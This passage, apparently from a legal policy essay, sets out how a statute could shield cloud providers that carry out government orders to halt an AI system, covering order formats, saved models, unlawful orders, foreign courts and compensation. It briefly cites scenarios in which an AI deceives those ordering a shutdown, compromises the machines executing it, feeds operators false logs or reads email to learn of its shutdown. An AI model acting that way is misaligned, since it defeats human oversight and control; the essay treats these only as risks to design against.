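Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. They warn that a capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would execute it. Presumably the system or a competitor could also send a false order. Providers need a quick way to check orders, and the shield should protect those that make the check.

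The order should name the statute, the machines, the action required, the start and end times, and an official who can answer questions. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials work out the least disruptive way to stop an incident and who controls it, and the order could record both. The order should also state what danger the agency found. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it. A written finding would at least give a judge something to review.

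The hardest choice is what to do about telephone calls. Congress could write either of these rules:

> This section protects a person only for acts done after the person receives a signed written order.

> An oral order has the same effect as a written one for four hours, if the person confirms it through the agency's published telephone number.

The four-hour rule suits an emergency better. In the midnight example, it would protect the provider from 11 p.m. until 3 a.m. if its lawyer called back to check the order. If no letter had arrived by then, the provider would have to restore the service. The statute should protect providers only when they comply with orders, not requests, or officials will make requests by telephone to avoid the paperwork. A provider that completes the check should keep its protection even if the order turns out to be forged, because the government designs the check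 and can improve it.

### Landlords, networks, power companies and staff

Stopping a computer may require several companies to act. Colgan and colleagues report that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection, so an order to the power company alone could fail. To cut the network, the government would have to reach many private firms, and missing one path can leave the computer connected. A landlord that turns off the generators has contracts with the provider and other tenants, even if it has none with the developer.

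A shield could protect only the companies that the order names. That gives the agency control, but an official at midnight may not know who owns the generators. A better rule would be:

> This section protects any person who receives the order or a copy of it and takes a step needed to carry it out. It also protects that person's employees and agents.

The provider would send the landlord a copy of the order, so both would know its limits. The clause should also cover a company whose own service fails because someone else obeyed the order, as section 707 of the Defense Production Act probably does. The shield should cover employees, and criminal as well as civil liability, because a developer could sue the engineer who revoked its credentials or complain to a state prosecutor under a computer crime law.

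### Suspension, saved models and restart

The *AI Kill Switch Act* requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how it has been operating. It does not specify whether the developer can get them back. A halt statute should define suspension as stopping the computation and blocking access, and should forbid deletion. The provider should save the run before stopping it if there is time and the agency considers it safe.

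Two rules for the saved model are possible:

> The provider must give the developer a copy of its saved model on request.

> The provider must keep the saved model and give nobody access to it until the order ends.

A developer that gets a copy of its files can resume work at another provider the next day, unless the order also binds the developer. But if the files are locked so that nobody can access them, a developer that has broken no law may lose months of commercial value while an agency finishes an investigation. Congress should choose the lock, but have it expire after 30 days unless a judge extends it. The statute should also forbid the provider to inspect the files and require the agency to get a warrant before inspecting them.

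Restarting a large run takes time because engineers must check the machines and reload the saved model. The shield should therefore last for a fixed period after the order ends, perhaps 48 hours, and longer only if the provider can show why it needs more. Without a grace period, the provider would be in breach as soon as the order expired, but with no time limit, it could leave the cluster off for another month and blame the halt.

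### Unlawful orders

A provider with complete immunity has little reason to question an unlawful order, since refusing is risky and obeying creates no liability. The telephone companies got their immunity only after they had complied. If a halt statute promised it in advance, an agency could use the statute against a developer that had criticised the President, and the provider might not object.

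A shield that fails whenever the order is invalid would be worse in an emergency, because a careful provider would wait for a court to rule on the order before complying. Congress can instead shield providers even when the order is invalid, and add safeguards against abuse.

Written certification is the quickest option. A senior official signs a statement that the legal conditions are met, which stops junior officials from acting alone and makes the signer accountable. But the letters to the telephone companies also came with high-level assurances, so certification offers little protection against a senior official who is wrong.

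Taking away protection for bad faith would deter a provider from helping with an order it knows to be illegal. The difficulty is the wording:

> This section applies even if a court later holds the order invalid, unless the person's belief in its validity was unreasonable.

> This section applies even if a court later holds the order invalid, unless the person knew it was invalid, or the order was unsigned, had expired, or cited no power under this Act.

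A reasonableness test would let the developer demand the provider's internal messages in almost every case. The actual-knowledge rule is better because a lawyer can check an order for a signature, a date and a statutory power within three hours. The rule would also exclude an instruction like Hegseth's post about Anthropic, which cited no statute authorising the ban.

Fast review by a judge is the most valuable safeguard, since it does not depend on the provider's willingness to resist. The developer has the motive, money and technical knowledge to fight the order. The statute should give the developer a copy of the order and let it bring a challenge directly, which the *AI Kill Switch Act* fails to do when the order goes to a host. The order could lapse after seven days unless the government persuades a judge that the danger is probably real. That would put the burden of proof on the government,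 as the telephone gambling cases did.

Notifying the developer by email could alert the AI to its own shutdown. Colgan and colleagues describe an agent that feeds its operators false logs, and such an agent might also read the developer's email. The agency should be able to notify a named executive by telephone, or delay notice for up to 24 hours if it gives the judge a reason.

### Providers that compete with the developer

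A provider may compete with the developer or have invested in it, as Amazon has in Anthropic. It could exaggerate a danger to stop a rival's training run, or be slow to obey an order to protect its investment. Amazon's warning in June showed how much influence a provider can have.

Congress could deny the shield to any provider with such an interest, but that would exclude the largest cloud companies and discourage honest warnings. It would do better to remove the reward for a dishonest one:

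> A person who knowingly gave the agency false information that helped bring about the order loses the protection of this section.

> A provider that uses the suspended machines for its own models receives no payment for them and must credit the developer with their market rent.

The copyright takedown law has a similar penalty for false complaints. The rule on machines matters because a provider short of chips could otherwise gain 100,000 accelerators by having a competitor halted. When a provider reports a danger, it should also have to disclose any stake in the developer or in competing models, so that officials know to seek a second opinion. The law should use penalties to deal with slow compliance, because a shield protects a company only when it obeys.

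### Excess, carelessness and other customers

If the shield covers only what the order expressly requires, a provider that switches off one machine too many is exposed. If it covers anything done in good faith, as IEEPA's does, the provider has little reason to be precise. A middle rule would read:

> This section covers steps reasonably necessary to comply in the time allowed. The person must restore any service outside the order as soon as reasonably possible.

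The same words would settle most claims by other customers in the building. The shield would bar their claims against the provider unless it could have separated their machines from the developer's before the deadline and failed to do so.

The law needs a separate rule for carelessness because a provider might follow the order exactly and still corrupt the saved model. Congress could protect providers from claims for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence, such as ignoring their own list of machines. That seems fair when engineers are working overnight to meet a government deadline, but only if the developer can claim its loss from the government.

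The shield should not bar claims for death or physical injury unless the victim or their family can bring the same claim against the United States. If a hospital's records ran on the same cluster as the developer's systems and a patient died because of the shutdown, a bar on all claims would leave the family with nothing. The agency should also have to ask the provider what else runs on the machines. The *AI Kill Switch Act* partly addresses this by directing the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules.

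### State-law claims, arbitration and lenders

Most of the developer's claims arise under state law, which Congress can override, but a general clause may not be enough to do so. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state regulation of airline services did not stop passengers from suing for breach of contract, because an airline chooses its own promises. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the pending FRONTIER Act would limit what states can require of AI developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, so it would not affect a developer's contract claim either.

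Arbitration creates another gap. IEEPA's good-faith clause bars liability "in any court", and an arbitrator is not a court. An arbitrator would probably apply the shield anyway, but if she misread it, a judge could rarely correct her, because federal law allows courts to overturn awards only on narrow grounds. A halt statute should cover both points expressly:

> No court, arbitrator or agency may hold a protected person liable under federal or state law, including for breach of contract, or require that person to restore the service while the order is in force.

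The final words apply to a developer that wants its machines back rather than money. The developer could still ask a judge to cancel the halt order itself.

Lenders need a separate clause. If the lost rent puts the provider in default, its lenders could seize the chips that the agency wants kept idle. Congress could suspend their rights for a time:

> A loss of revenue caused by the order is not a default until 30 days after the order ends. Interest continues to accrue, and anyone who acquires the machines must obey the order.

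A long suspension would raise its own takings problem. In *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let bankrupt farmers keep mortgaged land for five years, though it upheld a milder version two years later. Paying the provider promptly, so that it can pay its lenders, would be simpler.

### Data centres and courts abroad

Colgan and colleagues note that an AI agent might use computers outside American jurisdiction, so an agency may want its order to cover a provider's data centres in London or Frankfurt. Congress can order an American company to switch them off, but it cannot make foreign courts apply the liability shield.

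An English judge refused to apply a similar American order in *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust* (1987). President Reagan had used IEEPA to freeze Libyan deposits, including those at foreign branches of American banks. Bankers Trust obeyed and withheld about $292 million from a Libyan customer. The judge ordered it to pay, because English law governed the London account and allowed payment there. IEEPA's discharge clause, which would have ended the debt in an American court, did not protect the bank in the English one.

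A Dutch court likewise declined to apply American export controls in 1982. The United States had forbidden foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The court ordered one such subsidiary, Sensor Nederland, to deliver the goods to its French customer anyway.

A provider's defence would depend heavily on where the machines are, because English courts generally do not require a party to do something illegal in the country where the contract calls for performance. A provider that switched off a cluster in Virginia would have a good defence in London even if English law governed the contract. If the cluster were in London, the defence would be poor unless the British government had also ordered the shutdown.

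Congress could forbid American courts to enforce a foreign judgment against a provider that obeyed, as it did in 2010 for many foreign libel judgments. That would protect assets in the United States, but the big providers also have billions of dollars' worth of buildings and chips in Europe. A shield cannot protect those, so the government would have to promise to reimburse the provider. The scope of the order is another choice:

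> An order may cover only machines in the United States.

> An order may cover machines abroad if the agency certifies that the host government cannot act in time. The United States will indemnify the provider for any resulting foreign judgment or award.

The domestic rule is safer for providers, but it would let a developer avoid a halt by moving its saved model overseas. The wider rule is better. The certificate would encourage officials to ask allied governments for help first, which is useful because an order from the host government is the provider's best protection in that country's courts.

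### Who pays

Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets defence-related agencies give contractors terms that ordinary procurement law would forbid. Agencies have used it to indemnify companies for unusually hazardous work. The statute could protect a cloud provider, but only through a contract with the government, and the agency's head must approve the indemnity. The standard clause concerns injury and property damage, so it might not cover the developer's claim for breach of contract. It also excludes the contractor's lost profits and losses that result from bad faith by its senior managers. An agency could negotiate better terms in advance, but probably not in a few hours overnight.

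The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 gives makers and suppliers of vaccines and similar products broad immunity in a health emergency, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Injured people can apply to a fund, but it depends on money from Congress and covers only death and serious physical injury, and courts cannot review its decisions. The fund has received thousands of Covid-19 claims and paid very few. An AI developer would have good reason to distrust a halt law that copied this scheme.

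Patent law offers a better design. Under section 1498 of title 28, if a contractor uses someone's patented invention for the government with its consent, the patent owner cannot sue the contractor. It must sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". Congress added the protection for contractors in 1918, when patent suits threatened wartime production. A halt statute could do the same for cloud contracts:

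> A person whose claim this section bars may bring that claim only against the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims.

| Scheme | Developer's position | Provider's lost fees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity under Public Law 85-804 | Sues the provider, and the government reimburses it | Not covered by the standard clause | Needs a contract and high-level approval |
| Fund like the PREP Act's | Applies to an agency | Not covered unless Congress adds them | May have no money, and no court reviews its decisions |
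| Exclusive claim against the United States | Sues the government | Covered if the statute provides for them | Can take years |

The exclusive claim is the best of the three options for losses in the United States. The developer would sue the government instead of the provider and would not have to prove a taking. A permanent appropriation called the Judgment Fund would pay the court's awards, so the developer would not have to wait for Congress to appropriate the money. The statute should let the developer challenge the order in another court at the same time, which section 1500 would otherwise make difficult. The provider would still need an indemnity for foreign judgments.

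Taxpayers may object to compensating some of the richest companies in the world, especially if a developer has behaved recklessly. The statute should therefore let a developer recover only the cost of repeating lost work if the order was valid, and that cost plus the market value of the lost computing if it was not. It should exclude lost profits in both cases. A developer that caused the halt by violating a safety law should receive nothing and should reimburse the government for the rent it pays the provider.

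The provider should receive its contract rent, less any costs it saves and anything it earns from other customers. To help the provider make its loan payments, the government could advance 75 per cent, the share set by section 706 of the Communications Act, while the two sides argue about the rest. Congress might also require the agency to repay the Judgment Fund from its own budget, as it already does for contract disputes. That would discourage careless halts, though it could also make officials hesitate to order a necessary one.

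### The worked example under these rules

Suppose a valid order covers all 100,000 accelerators for 30 days. The rent for that period is $180 million, and the idle machines save perhaps $6 million in electricity, so the United States owes the provider $174 million and advances $130.5 million of it. The developer owes no rent. If its last saved copy was six hours old, repeating the lost work costs $1.5 million. The developer can claim that amount from the United States, but it cannot claim its $2 billion in lost profits from anyone.

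If a court later holds the order invalid, the provider keeps its protection and its payment. The developer can claim a further $72 million from the government for the extra cost of replacement machines. The developer could fairly object that this is too little for an unlawful order, but its lost profits would be hard to prove, and the threat of a $2 billion bill could deter lawful orders too.

Suppose the order covers 60,000 accelerators, but the provider can meet the deadline only by shutting down the whole hall. It restores the other 40,000 after 12 hours. The shield covers that interruption, and the government pays the $1.2 million in lost rent. If the provider instead leaves them off for the full 30 days through neglect, it loses $70.8 million in fees for the remaining time. It also faces a claim of about $28.3 million for replacement machines, and possibly one for lost sales.

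Finally, suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 accelerators are in London, under a contract governed by English law, and the British government has given no order. Even if the American order was valid, an English court could award the developer $7.2 million for replacing those accelerators for 30 days, and the United States would reimburse the provider. If they were in Virginia, the developer could recover only the cost of repeating lost work, so it would have a reason to ask for machines abroad.
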